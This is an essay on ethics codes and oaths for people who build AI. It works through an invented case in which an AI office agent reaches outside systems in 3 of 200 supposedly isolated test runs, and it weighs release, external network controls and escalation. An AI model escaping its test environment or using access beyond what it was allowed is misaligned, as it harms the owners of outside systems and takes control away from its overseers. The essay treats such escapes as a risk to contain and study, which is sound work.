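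None of these codes appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The newest is the NeurIPS code, which took several years to prepare (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, 2023). ICLR planned to review its code every year at first, but the published text still gives August 2020 as the date of its last review. The AAAI code dates from 2019. The ACM's current policies include both its own 2018 code and the 1999 Software Engineering Code. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* mentions a 2024 ACM presidential task force on the ACM code and a $5,000 project on the code's role in AI ethics, but no revised code seems to have followed yet.

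Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, citing the rise of AI as one reason (ICE, 2026). ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, drafted a code in February 2026, but modelled it on those of ICLR and the AAAI. So the codes an AI engineer can use today either predate AI agents that can act for hours without supervision or were written with research papers in mind.

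### How NSPE's review board handled AI

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has published an opinion on AI, but it concerns an engineer who uses AI rather than one who builds it. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a licensed environmental engineer no longer has the colleague who used to check their work. The engineer uses AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure, then checks the report thoroughly but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

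The board judged the two documents separately. It found that using AI to write the report was acceptable, since the engineer was competent and had checked the text, but that uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out technical citations were not. Using AI for the plans was also acceptable in principle, but the engineer acted unethically by sealing them without having kept responsible charge, which means personally controlling the work and being answerable for it. The board held that technical work produced by AI needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and that looking over a finished document doesn't amount to responsible charge. Software engineers who only review code that an AI agent wrote overnight would struggle to meet that standard.

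Parts of the opinion are less convincing. The board treated entering data into "open-source" AI software as much like publishing it, but an engineer can run open-source software on her own computer without sending the data anywhere. The board also reasoned that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure, then concluded that the engineer had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose its use unless the contract required her to. The opinion is more useful as a model of how to decide a case. The board stated the facts, asked narrow questions, compared the case with earlier ones about computer-aided design and a CD-ROM for novice designers, and cited a clause for each finding.

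### An invented case

In this invented case, a company is preparing to sell an AI agent that does office work on customers' computers. An engineer tested it 200 times in an environment that was supposed to have no outside connections, and in 3 of those runs it reached outside systems. Her manager calls this an artefact of the test and wants to release the agent in two days. The company expects about 10,000 runs in the first week after release, and the team can do 200 more test runs a day.

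The ACM's ethics committee has a method for making ethical decisions called CARE (Consider, Analyze, Review and Evaluate). The version in the 2018 booklet mostly concerns decisions that people have already made. ACM's *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021) adapts it to future decisions. The engineer first considers who might be affected and what she still needs to find out. She then analyses the rights, obligations and technical facts that bear on each option, reviews the limits on what she can do, and evaluates which option is fairest and how to monitor the result. If she thinks of a new option along the way, she starts again with that one. The method doesn't cover what to do if a manager rejects her answer.

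### What the figures support

Three events in 200 runs is a rate of 1.5%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different, and the standard exact calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. If customers' runs resemble the tests, the best estimate is about 150 events in 10,000 runs.

The manager could mean by "artefact" that the events never happened, perhaps because a monitoring tool logged blocked connections as successful. The engineer can probably check this in a few hours by reading three logs and asking whoever runs the outside systems. Some of the events may be genuine and others not, so it helps to know how much each possibility would change the estimate.

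| Genuine events in 200 runs | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Events to expect in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% | 150 (about 30 to 430) |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% | 100 (about 10 to 360) |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 50 (about 1 to 280) |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% | 0 (up to about 180) |

Even if the manager is right about all three events, 200 clean runs are too few to show that the agent is safe, because they would be consistent with as many as 180 events in the first week.

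He could also mean that the events were real but happened only because somebody left a gap in the test environment. The gap explains how the agent could get out, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because the agent still used the gap, and customers will give it ordinary network access, which has many more openings than the test had.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. If all three events came from 20 runs in which the agent had to download files, the rate for those tasks was 15%, and the total after release will depend on how often customers ask for downloads. The figures also don't measure harm. Reaching an outside system might mean loading a public web page or logging in with a password the agent found, and the engineer needs to know which happened before she describes the danger to anyone.

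### Who is affected, and which clauses apply

The owners of the outside systems could lose the most, yet they have the least say in the decision. They don't know about the test and may never hear of the product. Customers could also suffer, because the agent will use their names and passwords. The company, the manager and the engineer's colleagues would benefit from an on-time release, but they would benefit more from avoiding an incident. The engineer should also ask whose expertise is missing, as the CARE questions prompt her to. Here, it is probably a network security specialist's.

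Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code allows an engineer to approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe. She can't have that belief about the agent while three escapes remain unexplained, so she shouldn't approve the release today. Under clause 3.09 and the IEEE's rule on honest estimates, she should report the interval as well as the 1.5%. It would be as wrong for her to announce that there will be 430 incidents as for the manager to announce that there will be none.

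The ACM's Principles 1.2 and 2.5 require her to report the risk and require the company to take extraordinary care with it. Principle 1.3 requires full disclosure of a system's limitations to the people who need to know about them, who surely include customers. Principle 3.7 would matter more if the first customers were hospitals or government offices. None of the codes contains an acceptable rate of escape, a minimum number of test runs or a definition of an adequate test environment, so the engineer and her company have to set these themselves.

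### Choosing among the options

Releasing the agent in two days without changes would be hard to reconcile with any of these codes. Cancelling it would be premature because nobody has read the logs yet.

The team could run more tests as a compromise, but two days allow only 400 more runs. If the team fixed the fault and all 400 were clean, the results would still be consistent with a rate as high as about 0.9%, or some 90 events in 10,000 runs. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take nearly 3,700 clean runs, or more than 18 days of testing.

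A better option is to make escape difficult whatever the agent tries. The team could block every network address except those on an approved list, using controls that sit outside the agent and that it can't change. A security specialist can test these controls without waiting for rare events. The company could then release the agent to a few customers who have seen the test results, and count the blocked attempts before selling it more widely. The controls wouldn't be perfect, because an agent can sometimes use an approved system to reach one that isn't approved.

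The engineer should therefore refuse to approve a general release and recommend the restricted one, which should wait until the team has explained the three events and tested the controls. Telling customers about the risk isn't enough, because they can accept it only for themselves, not for strangers whose systems the agent might enter.

### Escalating inside and outside the company

She should first give the manager her findings and recommendation in writing. The ACM's Principle 4.1 and clause 6.12 of the Software Engineering Code both favour raising a concern with the people involved, although clause 6.12 makes an exception where this would be impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. With two days left, she can't wait a day for the manager to reply. If he insists on releasing the agent unchanged, she should go to someone with the power to stop him, such as the head of security, because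 the Software Engineering Code requires her to report problems to her employer, and her manager is not her employer.

The company may also have to contact the owners of the systems that the agent reached. Under the ACM's Principle 2.9, computing professionals should take steps to ensure that people affected by a data breach are told promptly and clearly. Notifying the owners sends information outside the company, but it is an ordinary company duty, not whistleblowing. The engineer should press for it separately from the argument about the release date.

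The codes differ most over what she may do if the company's leaders understand the evidence and still overrule her.

| Code | Reporting a danger outside the company | Employer's confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| ACM and AAAI | Whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act | Disclose only evidence of a violation, and only to appropriate authorities |
| IEEE | Disclose promptly; no recipient named | No specific rule |
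| IEEE Computer Society | Disclose to "appropriate persons or authorities" | Keep private where consistent with the law and the public interest |
| ICLR | Use the conference's procedures; inform anyone who may deploy the system | Same exception as the ACM |
| NeurIPS | Report violations of its code to the conference hotline | No specific rule |

The Software Engineering Code gives her the most support for reporting outside the company, since it covers potential dangers and doesn't protect secrets when keeping them would go against the public interest. Under the ACM's code, she would have to argue that releasing the agent violates the code. She could do so if leaders knew the agent had entered other people's systems and still released it without controls, because that falls well short of the extraordinary care the code requires.

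In Case 82-5, an older NSPE opinion summarised in EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, an engineer at a defence company reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer rejected the reports. NSPE's board found that he had an ethical right to take the matter further but no obligation to do so, and noted that the case involved public money rather than danger to public health or safety. By that reasoning, the AI engineer would have a right to report the problem outside her company if the agent had only wasted another company's computing time, and might have an obligation to if it could shut down a hospital's network. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* states that the board's opinions are not legal advice, so before acting she should find out whether the law would protect her.

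If she does go outside, a confidential report to an authority is usually better than publication. Another of the ACM's fictional cases concerns Quinn, a researcher who builds a tool that links anonymised medical, genetic and social media data. Quinn finds a bug that the team rates as low priority, worries that there may be others, and suggests publishing the source code so that outsiders can check it. The ACM approved of seeking review but advised against publication, because other people could use the tool to identify patients. It recommended more discreet options, such as sharing the code on request under restricted terms. If she posted the agent's logs online, other people could similarly learn from them how to get an agent out of a test environment.

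### Keeping a record

The engineer should record events as they happen, because people will remember the two days differently if something goes wrong. Clause 2.06 of the Software Engineering Code requires engineers to document problems, collect evidence and report promptly when they think a project is likely to fail or cause trouble. A useful first entry might read: "The agent reached outside systems in 3 of 200 runs (1.5%; 95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%). We don't yet know why. I can't approve a general release until we have explained all three events and tested network controls."

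Later entries should cover what the logs showed, which options she proposed, who decided and what reasons they gave. She should also record what would change her mind, such as proof that all three connections failed, so that the manager knows what evidence to look for. She should keep the record in the company's system, because taking copies home could breach her duty of confidentiality, and clause 2.03 allows her to use an employer's property only in authorised ways.

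### Common mistakes

People on either side of a dispute can find a clause to quote. The manager could cite the ACM's Principle 2.3, under which professionals follow their organisation's policies, and leave out the exception for a compelling ethical reason. The engineer could cite the whistleblowing sentence in Principle 1.2 and leave out the warning immediately after it. The ACM teaches students to avoid this selective quoting with the example of Pat, who is writing a guidance system for a bomb meant to destroy missile sites. Pat decides that accurate targeting doesn't matter, because the blast is large and Principle 1.2 allows intentional harm if it is justified. The students then search the rest of the code for the people and duties Pat missed. One of these duties is in Principle 1.2 itself, which requires professionals to minimise even justified harm.

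Another mistake is to treat a code as a procedure that produces the answer. When the ACM announced the 2018 revision of its code, Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead the revision, said that "the Code has not been designed as an algorithm for solving ethical problems." The Software Engineering Code and the AAAI's contain similar warnings. An engineer who counted clauses in the invented case might find five in favour of delay and two in favour of release, but Principles 1.2, 2.5 and 2.9 all express much the same concern about risk, so she would be counting it three times. The decision depended far more on what the logs showed and whether network controls would work, neither of which she could learn from a code.

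Engineers can also report a problem before they have checked it. If an engineer told a regulator that an AI agent had hacked three companies, and the logs then showed three blocked connections, she would have needlessly harmed her employer and made her next warning easier to ignore. By contrast, in the ACM's fictional case of Corazón, a maker of heart implants, a researcher demonstrates a flaw in the implant's wireless link and then works with the company's technical leaders to determine that the risk of harm is negligible. The ACM praised the company's response, though it noted that there was still too little evidence to determine how risky one design choice was.

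But checking can become an excuse for delay, and the IEEE requires members to disclose dangers promptly. The Software Engineering Code requires only reasonable belief, which is well short of certainty. The engineer should tell her manager and the security team about the three unexplained events at once, since a mistaken internal warning does little harm. She can then set a deadline for reading the logs, perhaps noon the next day. If the logs are still unclear by then, she should say so to whoever can postpone the release.

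## Oaths proposed for scientists and engineers

The engineer in the invented case had to look up her duties in codes she might never have read. Supporters of oaths would rather she had started her career by promising, aloud and in front of colleagues, to keep her main duties. Since 1945, scientists, engineers and mathematicians have proposed many such oaths, usually modeled on the Hippocratic oath.

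### What doctors promise

Nobody knows who wrote the Hippocratic oath or who first used it, though scholars often date it to the fourth century BCE. In Michael North's translation of *The Hippocratic Oath* (2002), a new physician calls on Apollo and other healing gods to witness a "contract". He must treat his teacher like a parent and give his teacher's children free lessons if they want to learn. He promises to use diets to benefit his patients, to leave surgery to people trained in it, and not to give anyone a lethal drug or a woman the means of abortion. He also promises not to seduce anyone in the homes he visits and to keep private matters secret. He hopes to enjoy life and lasting respect if he keeps the oath, and asks for the opposite if he breaks it.

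The phrase "First, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath. According to Tales of Times Forgotten's *Busting Misconceptions about the Hippocratic Oath* (2019), the closest line is the promise to "do no harm or injustice to them [the patients]". "First" would rank avoiding harm above everything else, but the physician promises to help and to avoid harm in the same sentence, without ranking them. Both promises apply only to his patients. Most of the scientists who adapted the oath replaced the patient with humanity, which makes the promise far broader and much harder to check.

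Few medical students now swear anything close to the original Hippocratic Oath. AAMC's *The solemn truth about medical oaths* reports that more than half of American medical school graduations in 2015 used an oath unique to the school, compared with 9% in 1982. Researchers who read 105 of these oaths found no element common to all of them, although most included confidentiality, avoiding harm, respect for teachers and the integrity of the profession. When Yale dropped its old oath in 2000, students considered going back to the Hippocratic one but didn't want to promise things they couldn't deliver, so they wrote their own.

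Medical schools still use different oaths. The Wall Street Journal's *Med Schools Are Over Their Politics Fever* (2026) reports that in August 2026 new students at Emory recited an oath close to the ancient wording but without swearing by Apollo, while those at Penn State recited a version that Louis Lasagna, a medical school dean, wrote in 1964. Lauris Kaldjian, a bioethicist whom the AAMC interviewed, worries about this variety because a common oath would help the public see that doctors share a set of values.

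*Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools* (Green, 2017) reports that 43% of American medical schools still use the original Hippocratic Oath. But the survey it cites, *The Use and Relevance of the Hippocratic Oath in 2015* (Dossabhoy, Feng and Desai), counted schools that used either the classic oath or a modified version. Of the 27 British schools that replied to Green, 19 required an oath at graduation, all of them modern versions. Seven schools said the oath marked the step from student to professional, seven mentioned tradition, and only five mentioned professional values that affect patient care.

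Doctors face no explicit penalty for breaking the Hippocratic Oath, according to *A Revised Hippocratic Oath for the Era of Digital Health*. A British doctor who reveals a patient's secrets can lose her licence, but only because she has broken the rules of her regulator, the General Medical Council. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) suggests that doctors swear the oath because they are already ethical, and that it works as an easily remembered summary of their training, standards and regulation. If he is right, another occupation could adopt an oath without its members behaving much more ethically.

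### What engineers promise

Canada has the oldest such ceremony for engineers. The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 76 people, according to the Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*. In 1922 Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer and professor at the University of Toronto, proposed a ceremony in which graduates would commit themselves to high standards. He asked Rudyard Kipling to write it, and six engineers went through the first Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer in Montreal on 25 April 1925. For the ceremony's centenary, the wardens who run it rewrote much of the text around the promise, which they call the Obligation. They kept the Obligation itself and the iron ring that each engineer receives as a reminder of it.

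*The Calling of an Engineer* (Laughton, 2026), a briefing for students in Ottawa, gives the full wording of the engineers' pledge. Engineers hold an iron chain and pledge that, to the best of their knowledge and power, they will not "tolerate or pass" bad workmanship or faulty material. They promise to give their full care, seek no improper gain and resist professional jealousy. They ask pardon in advance for their "assured failures and derelictions", and hope that the memory of the promise will restrain them when they are tempted or tired.

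The Obligation's ban on passing bad work is unusually concrete. It covers engineers who approve someone else's bad work as well as those who do their own badly, so it would apply to a safety tester who signs off a system she knows to be faulty. But the Obligation does not mention the public or its safety. Engineers make the promise before their mentors and peers, and it is mostly about doing good work and treating people decently, so an engineer could build something dangerous without breaking the promise if she built it well.

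The Canadian engineers' admission at the outset that they will sometimes fall short is also unusual, and it probably makes their promise easier to take seriously. The Yale students, by contrast, rejected an oath they expected to break.

Laughton calls the Obligation "an expression of intent". Attendance is voluntary, and the ring does not affect whether a person is qualified to practise. An engineer who passes faulty material may have to answer to a provincial regulator, an employer or a court, but the wardens cannot impose a penalty.

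American engineers tried to import the ceremony in the 1960s but, according to Order of the Engineer's *Our History*, met obstacles including copyright, so they created a similar ceremony of their own. About 170 students and staff took part in the first, at Cleveland State University on 4 June 1970. In the American promise, as given in University of Alabama in Huntsville's *The Order of the Engineer*, engineers pledge integrity and fair dealing, agree to take part in "none but honest enterprises", and promise to give their skill "without reservation for the public good" when needed. They also accept an obligation to serve humanity by making the best use of "Earth's precious wealth".

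The American text includes a duty to the public, but it is less specific than the Canadian one about what an engineer must refuse. A company can honestly sell a dangerous product if it describes the dangers. The consequences of breaking the promise are slight. The organisers call it a contract that engineers make "with themselves", and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Order of the Engineer FAQ* confirms that members pay no dues and attend no meetings.

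The Canadian wardens count more than half a million participants in their ceremony, and Order of the Engineer's *The Celebration* gives a similar total for the one in the United States. Since Canada has far fewer engineers, a much larger share of the profession has taken part there. An AI engineer with a degree in mathematics or physics would not usually qualify for either ceremony, because both are mainly for people with accredited engineering degrees.

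### Pledges for scientists after 1945

Scientists began asking for an oath because work done well can also cause harm. Bad workmanship can make a bridge collapse, but the atomic bomb killed people because scientists had done their work well, so a promise to avoid bad workmanship would not have prevented those deaths.

In September 1945 Gene Weltfish, an anthropologist at Columbia University, proposed an oath for all scientists in the journal Scientific Monthly. According to TIME, she was shocked by the horrors of a war in which scientists' work had been decisive. Scientists taking the oath would pledge to use their knowledge "for the good of humanity" and against "the ruthless intent of men", and to work with fellow scientists "of whatever nation, creed or color". They would owe this duty to humanity rather than to their own country. Weltfish named no work that a scientist must refuse, and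 TIME reported the oath as her own proposal, without the backing of a scientific society.

The philosopher Karl Popper took up the idea in a 1968 lecture in Vienna, also with nuclear weapons in mind. He argued that pure scientists once had only one special responsibility, to search for the truth, but that this happy situation was over. Popper noticed that the Hippocratic oath was for apprentices, not graduates, so he wanted students to take his version at the start of their training. They would promise first to help knowledge grow, then to respect their teachers and be loyal to others in science, and finally to put loyalty to humanity above the rest.

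Popper's ranking is more useful than Weltfish's general appeal because it addresses a conflict that scientists face. Under it, a student who learns that her supervisor's project is dangerous owes him loyalty but owes humanity more. She must still work out for herself what humanity needs. Popper outlined what the oath should cover and left others to organise any ceremony like the engineers'.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) identified sixteen oaths proposed for scientists or engineers during the twentieth century, most of them after 1970. Meredith Thring, an engineering professor who suggested one in 1971, said in The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* that some developments were now big enough "to involve survival or destruction". A group made up mostly of Argentine astrophysicists wrote the Buenos Aires Oath, which Science for Peace's *An Oath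 for Scientists?* reprints. Scientists who take it promise never to work merely for money or prestige, or only because an employer or political leader tells them to. They must personally believe that the research is "truly in the best interests of society and peace".

The best-known campaigner was Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist who called for a voluntary Hippocratic oath when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century* (Rotblat, 1999), he described changes that threatened "the very existence of the human species" and named scientific progress as the main cause of the century's changes. In November 1999, in the journal *Science*, he endorsed a pledge by the founders of Student Pugwash, a student offshoot of the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons.

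In British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath*, signers promise to work for a world that uses science responsibly and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. They also promise not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment". The word "intended" seriously limits this last promise, which covers a chemist who makes nerve gas for an army but not one who carelessly lets a poison into a river. Most people worried about AI accidents are worried about harm that nobody intends, so they would have to rely mainly on the promise to consider ethical implications before acting.

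Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reports that Rotblat's campaign drew interest from scientists and science administrators around the world, and that he held informal talks with members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. British Pugwash still invites people to sign the pledge. But scientists don't need to sign it to graduate, publish or get a job, and those most likely to sign already worry about misuse. Rotblat seems to have understood that individual promises would not be enough. In Physics World's *The social conscience of scientists* (1999), he also asked learned societies to pay more attention to the ethics of science.

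### Whether scientists can keep such a promise

Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London, answered Rotblat in 2002. He argued that scientists cannot promise to avoid harmful research because they can't predict what they will discover or how others will use it. In the 1960s, biologists moved the nuclei of older frog cells into eggs to find out whether cells lose genes as an embryo develops. Some of the eggs grew into cloned frogs, and the biologists helped to found cloning without having set out to do so.

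The example is good but supports a narrower conclusion than Wolpert's. Rotblat criticised scientists for avoiding responsibility for the "likely consequences" of their actions, and nobody in the frog laboratories would have broken a promise about likely consequences. Consequences also become easier to foresee as work gets closer to a product. A scientist can't know where a study of embryos will lead, but an engineer who gives a machine access to customers' passwords has a fair idea of what could go wrong. Wolpert himself accepted that ethical questions arise when people apply science to make a product.

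He also thought the pledge would stop scientists from doing any military work. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western physicists for their lofty moral position if they had refused to build the atomic bomb and Germany had then built one and won the war. Rotblat himself had joined the bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one.

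People who take the last pledge in the table, which comes from a collection at UC Davis, promise never to help design, make or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or do research they have reason to believe others will use for that purpose. A physicist who had taken this pledge would have had to refuse if a government asked in 1943 for help building an atomic bomb before Germany could.

| Pledge | Whom or what it is meant to protect | Could the physicist take the job? |
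|---|---|---|
| Weltfish | Humanity | Yes, if she sees the bomb as a defence against "the ruthless intent of men" |
| Popper | Humanity, ahead of teachers and fellow scientists | Unclear; she must judge which choice serves humanity |
| Buenos Aires | Society and peace | Only if she is personally convinced; the government's request isn't enough |
| Student Pugwash | People and the environment | Probably not, unless she can call the bomb's purpose deterrence |
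| Weapons pledge | Anyone those weapons could harm | No |

Under the first four pledges, the physicist has to rely largely on her own judgement, as she would without a pledge. Only the weapons pledge gives her a definite answer, and many people would think that answer wrong for 1943. That pledge could also list only weapons that were already known when it was written.

Wolpert also complained, much as Florman did about engineers, that experts shouldn't decide ethical questions for the public. He wanted scientists to publish what they know and how people might apply it, and elected representatives to decide what to do. This objection is stronger against the Buenos Aires Oath, under which scientists act on their own view of society's interests, than against a promise to think and speak up. His approach also works only if scientists are free to publish. An employee whose company keeps her results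 secret would have to break a confidence to inform the public.

Other critics feared how institutions might use an oath. Irving Lerch, director of international scientific affairs at the American Physical Society, wrote in 2001 that many scientists remembered the oaths of the 1950s, which were meant to rid American universities of socialists and had "disastrous results". He also doubted that scientists could agree on what they were promising, because groups disagree about whether the same work is socially constructive or exploitative. At an AAAS meeting in 2000, critics said that opponents of stem cell research and other disputed fields could use an oath to suppress that research.

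The comparison with the 1950s largely doesn't apply to a voluntary pledge, since nobody loses a job for refusing it. But making the pledge voluntary makes it harder to answer another objection from the meeting, that an oath would be ineffective. If universities and employers required the oath, it would reach people who don't care about it, but their promises would probably be insincere. Supporters reply that even someone who breaks an oath in secret knows she has broken it. That may well restrain someone who meant the oath, but not someone who signed because her colleagues did.

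Lerch wanted scientists' education to include ethics, and he wanted a real exchange between scientists and the public, with any rules open to constant renegotiation. An oath is hard to renegotiate because people expect to keep the same promise for life.

### King's code and the public relations objection

In 2001, the biologist John Sulston, who won a Nobel Prize the following year, gave another reason for an oath. He worried about employers who wanted scientists to withhold part of the truth, and thought a public promise to cause no harm and be wholly truthful would help protect those who refused. Ray Spier, a professor of science and engineering ethics who was preparing a 20-point code of conduct, replied that "Oaths are not the way ahead".

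In September 2007 David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, presented a "Universal Ethical Code for Scientists", which newspapers called a Hippocratic oath. It has seven principles under the headings of rigour, respect and responsibility. Under the code, scientists should keep their skills up to date, prevent corrupt practices and declare conflicts of interest. They should make sure their work is "lawful and justified", and minimise and justify any harm to people, animals or the environment. They must not knowingly mislead anyone about science.

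King's code was partly a response to a loss of trust in science. The South Korean cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk had recently been disgraced for fraud, and other frauds had also damaged confidence. King therefore put more emphasis than Rotblat on honesty and duties to colleagues, and less on refusing dangerous work. His code would have allowed the physicist of 1943 to build her bomb if she thought it justified, because the work was lawful.

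A government adviser who wants to restore public confidence has an obvious interest in looking good, so people may suspect that such documents are public relations. Critics at the AAAS meeting had already predicted that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did. But the aim isn't necessarily bad, because people have reason to trust scientists more if scientists become more honest. The Royal Society supported the draft in 2006 partly because it thought the code would help whistleblowers. A scientist could judge the sincerity of an institution that adopted the code better by asking whether it has ever sided with an employee who used the code than by reading the wording.

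### Oaths for modellers and mathematicians

After the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied on models that failed, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, two specialists in mathematical finance, proposed a much more practical oath. Their short Hippocratic oath appeared in a 2009 manifesto for financial modellers. Modellers promise to remember that the world doesn't satisfy their equations and never to sacrifice reality for elegance without explaining why. They also promise not to give users "false comfort" about a model's accuracy, and to state its assumptions and oversights. They accept that their models could change people's lives and the wider economy in ways the oath calls "beyond my comprehension".

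Wolpert thought that scientists couldn't promise to avoid harm because they couldn't foresee it. Derman and Wilmott made this limit part of their oath, in which a modeller promises to admit what she can't foresee. Her duty is mainly to the model's users, whom she can usually identify, and a colleague can check whether she wrote down the assumptions. But the oath doesn't stop her from building something that ought not to exist, as long as she discloses every weakness.

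Other proposals covered neighbouring fields. An oath for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, was drafted in 2002, but Chiodo reports that only 75 researchers had signed it by 2009. Cathy O'Neil called for an oath for data scientists in 2016, while admitting that it might be "insufficient for the task that lies ahead". In 2019 Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster, called for one for mathematicians. According to Chiodo, mathematicians tend to ask for an oath after a disaster, and usually only for the branch that caused it. Fry's call was broader because it covered all of mathematics, whose graduates often work under other job titles, including software engineer.

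Chiodo, who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, calls an oath for them "necessary, but not sufficient". The main problem he sees is that mathematicians have no equivalent of a patient. A doctor can usually see her patient, who has agreed to the treatment and can report that it isn't working. Someone who designs an advertising algorithm affects her employer, the advertisers, the website's users and the people who see the advertisements. Their interests conflict, and she may never meet any of them. Mathematicians also have no national accreditation body to swear the oath to and no agreed view of what counts as harm.

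Chiodo acknowledges that engineers and computer scientists have written codes even though they also work at a distance from the people they affect. He therefore wants mathematicians to take other steps before adopting an oath. Universities and companies could quickly add ethics to their mission statements. Mathematical societies should then call for ethics courses in accredited degrees, write an international code that puts the public interest first, and set up a complaints procedure with published findings. Chiodo expects this to take a generation or two, after which an oath would be "a natural final step".

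This makes "necessary" a slightly odd word, since most of the benefit would come before the oath. Medicine developed in a different order, with an oath many centuries before licensing boards. That precedent gives limited support for starting with an oath, because we know little about who swore it in the ancient world and less about whether they kept it. The 75 signatures in operations research are more recent evidence and support Chiodo's order.

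## Drafting an oath for people who build AI

Chiodo thinks mathematicians should wait a generation or two for an oath, but people who want one for AI engineers have already written at least six texts since 2018.

### From a question to six texts

In the foreword to Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, its head of AI research, asked whether coders might one day have a Hippocratic oath as doctors do. "That could make sense," they answered, but they didn't draft one. They also said it was unrealistic to expect ethical principles to be enough without new laws. According to Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*, Smith said in Singapore later that year that the company had started to call for such an oath, based on "do no harm", and that students around the world were writing their own versions. But he warned that if people agreed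 only on ethics, "only ethical people will design AI systems ethically".

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, saw the idea in the Microsoft book and wrote a full text in March 2018. He adapted Louis Lasagna's 1964 oath for doctors, often line by line. For example, he replaced the promise to avoid "overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism" with one to avoid over-optimism and uninformed pessimism. He also added a promise to consider whether a system perpetuates old biases or creates new inequality.

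John Frank Weaver, an American technology lawyer, thought Etzioni's draft still sounded too medical. In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, Weaver (2020) offered ten short promises instead, such as putting people before technical achievements and working to reduce harmful effects. Nikolaos Siafakas, a physician in the computer science department at the University of Crete, was more worried about AI that becomes smarter than people. In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, Siafakas (2021) wrote an oath that bans work on several kinds of weapon and ends with a promise to improve human life throughout the universe.

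Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, had the idea for an AI engineers' oath while watching her son recite an oath at a medical school ceremony. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025), she named it the Hinton Oath, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control. She called it a starting place for people who understand the field better than she does.

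### The Oxford Oath

The most recent text comes from the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a project at Oxford's theology faculty, funded by the John Templeton Foundation. Drake (2026) explains in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* that people in the industry had asked the faculty for ethical guidance. Lyndon Drake, who runs the project day to day, is a college chaplain with a doctorate in AI. About twenty theologians, philosophers, lawyers and technologists worked on a first draft at a workshop on 22 and 23 September 2025, and industry professionals have since suggested changes, some anonymously.

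OCTAI has published a draft of the oath in its *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, and anyone can propose amendments on GitHub. Engineers begin with either "In the presence of God" or "In the light of truth and my conscience", then make ten promises before witnesses. The promises include bringing "optimism and caution" to their work, making it "governable and an enabler of proper human judgement", and building "with restraint". Most OCTAI members are religious, but they wrote the oath for secular engineers too.

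In June 2026 Drake wanted to reflect for some more months before forming a fellowship of people who have taken the oath, since it ought to last a very long time. OCTAI has meanwhile invited people to sign its *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which serves as the oath's preamble. The letter had 97 confirmed signatories by late May 2026, but signing it is not the same as swearing the oath.

No leading AI laboratory, university or professional society appears to have adopted any of these oaths. The clearest adopter is The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona. Weaver reports that it required its AI students to sign an "ethical contract" of eleven promises, including one to "disobey unjust requests".

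### Choices for the drafter

| Oath | Who is owed the duty | Kind of promise | When and where people make it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | Humanity and people the software affects | Mostly ideals | At university, before graduation | Nothing specified |
| The Academy.ai | Humanity | Ideals, plus refusing unjust requests | At the school | Nothing specified |
| Weaver | People the work affects, and society | Duties of care; no banned projects | At work, when hired | The employer could enforce it as part of the contract |
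| Siafakas | Humanity | Bans on weapons, cyberwar and other acts, plus ideals | At graduation or on receiving a licence | Loss of the right to work in AI |
| Suskind | People and the planet | Ideals, plus bans on deceptive or uncontrollable systems | Not specified; she hopes for a ceremony like medicine's | Nothing specified |
| Oxford | Humanity | Virtues and aims | During a career, before witnesses | Other signers may question the person |

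Most of these drafters replaced the patient with humanity, as Rotblat and others had done for scientists. Weaver's "people who my work will impact" is more useful, because an engineer can at least try to list them. Weaver also reprints a 2004 pledge by Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, in which developers promise to do no harm "to the software entrusted to me" and to devote themselves to the welfare of the project. This is a poor choice, because an engineer who discovered that the project was dangerous would already have promised to serve it.

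Few of the drafts deal directly with the case where an employer wants something harmful, although that is when an engineer would most need her promise. Siafakas asks too much by requiring scientists to take all necessary steps to prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger". Few people could sincerely swear to risk their lives over a disputed test result. People who sign OCTAI's letter probably promise too little. They agree to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" and acknowledge that some workers have much less power to speak out than others. This is fair to junior engineers, but it also lets anyone justify staying silent by calling it wise.

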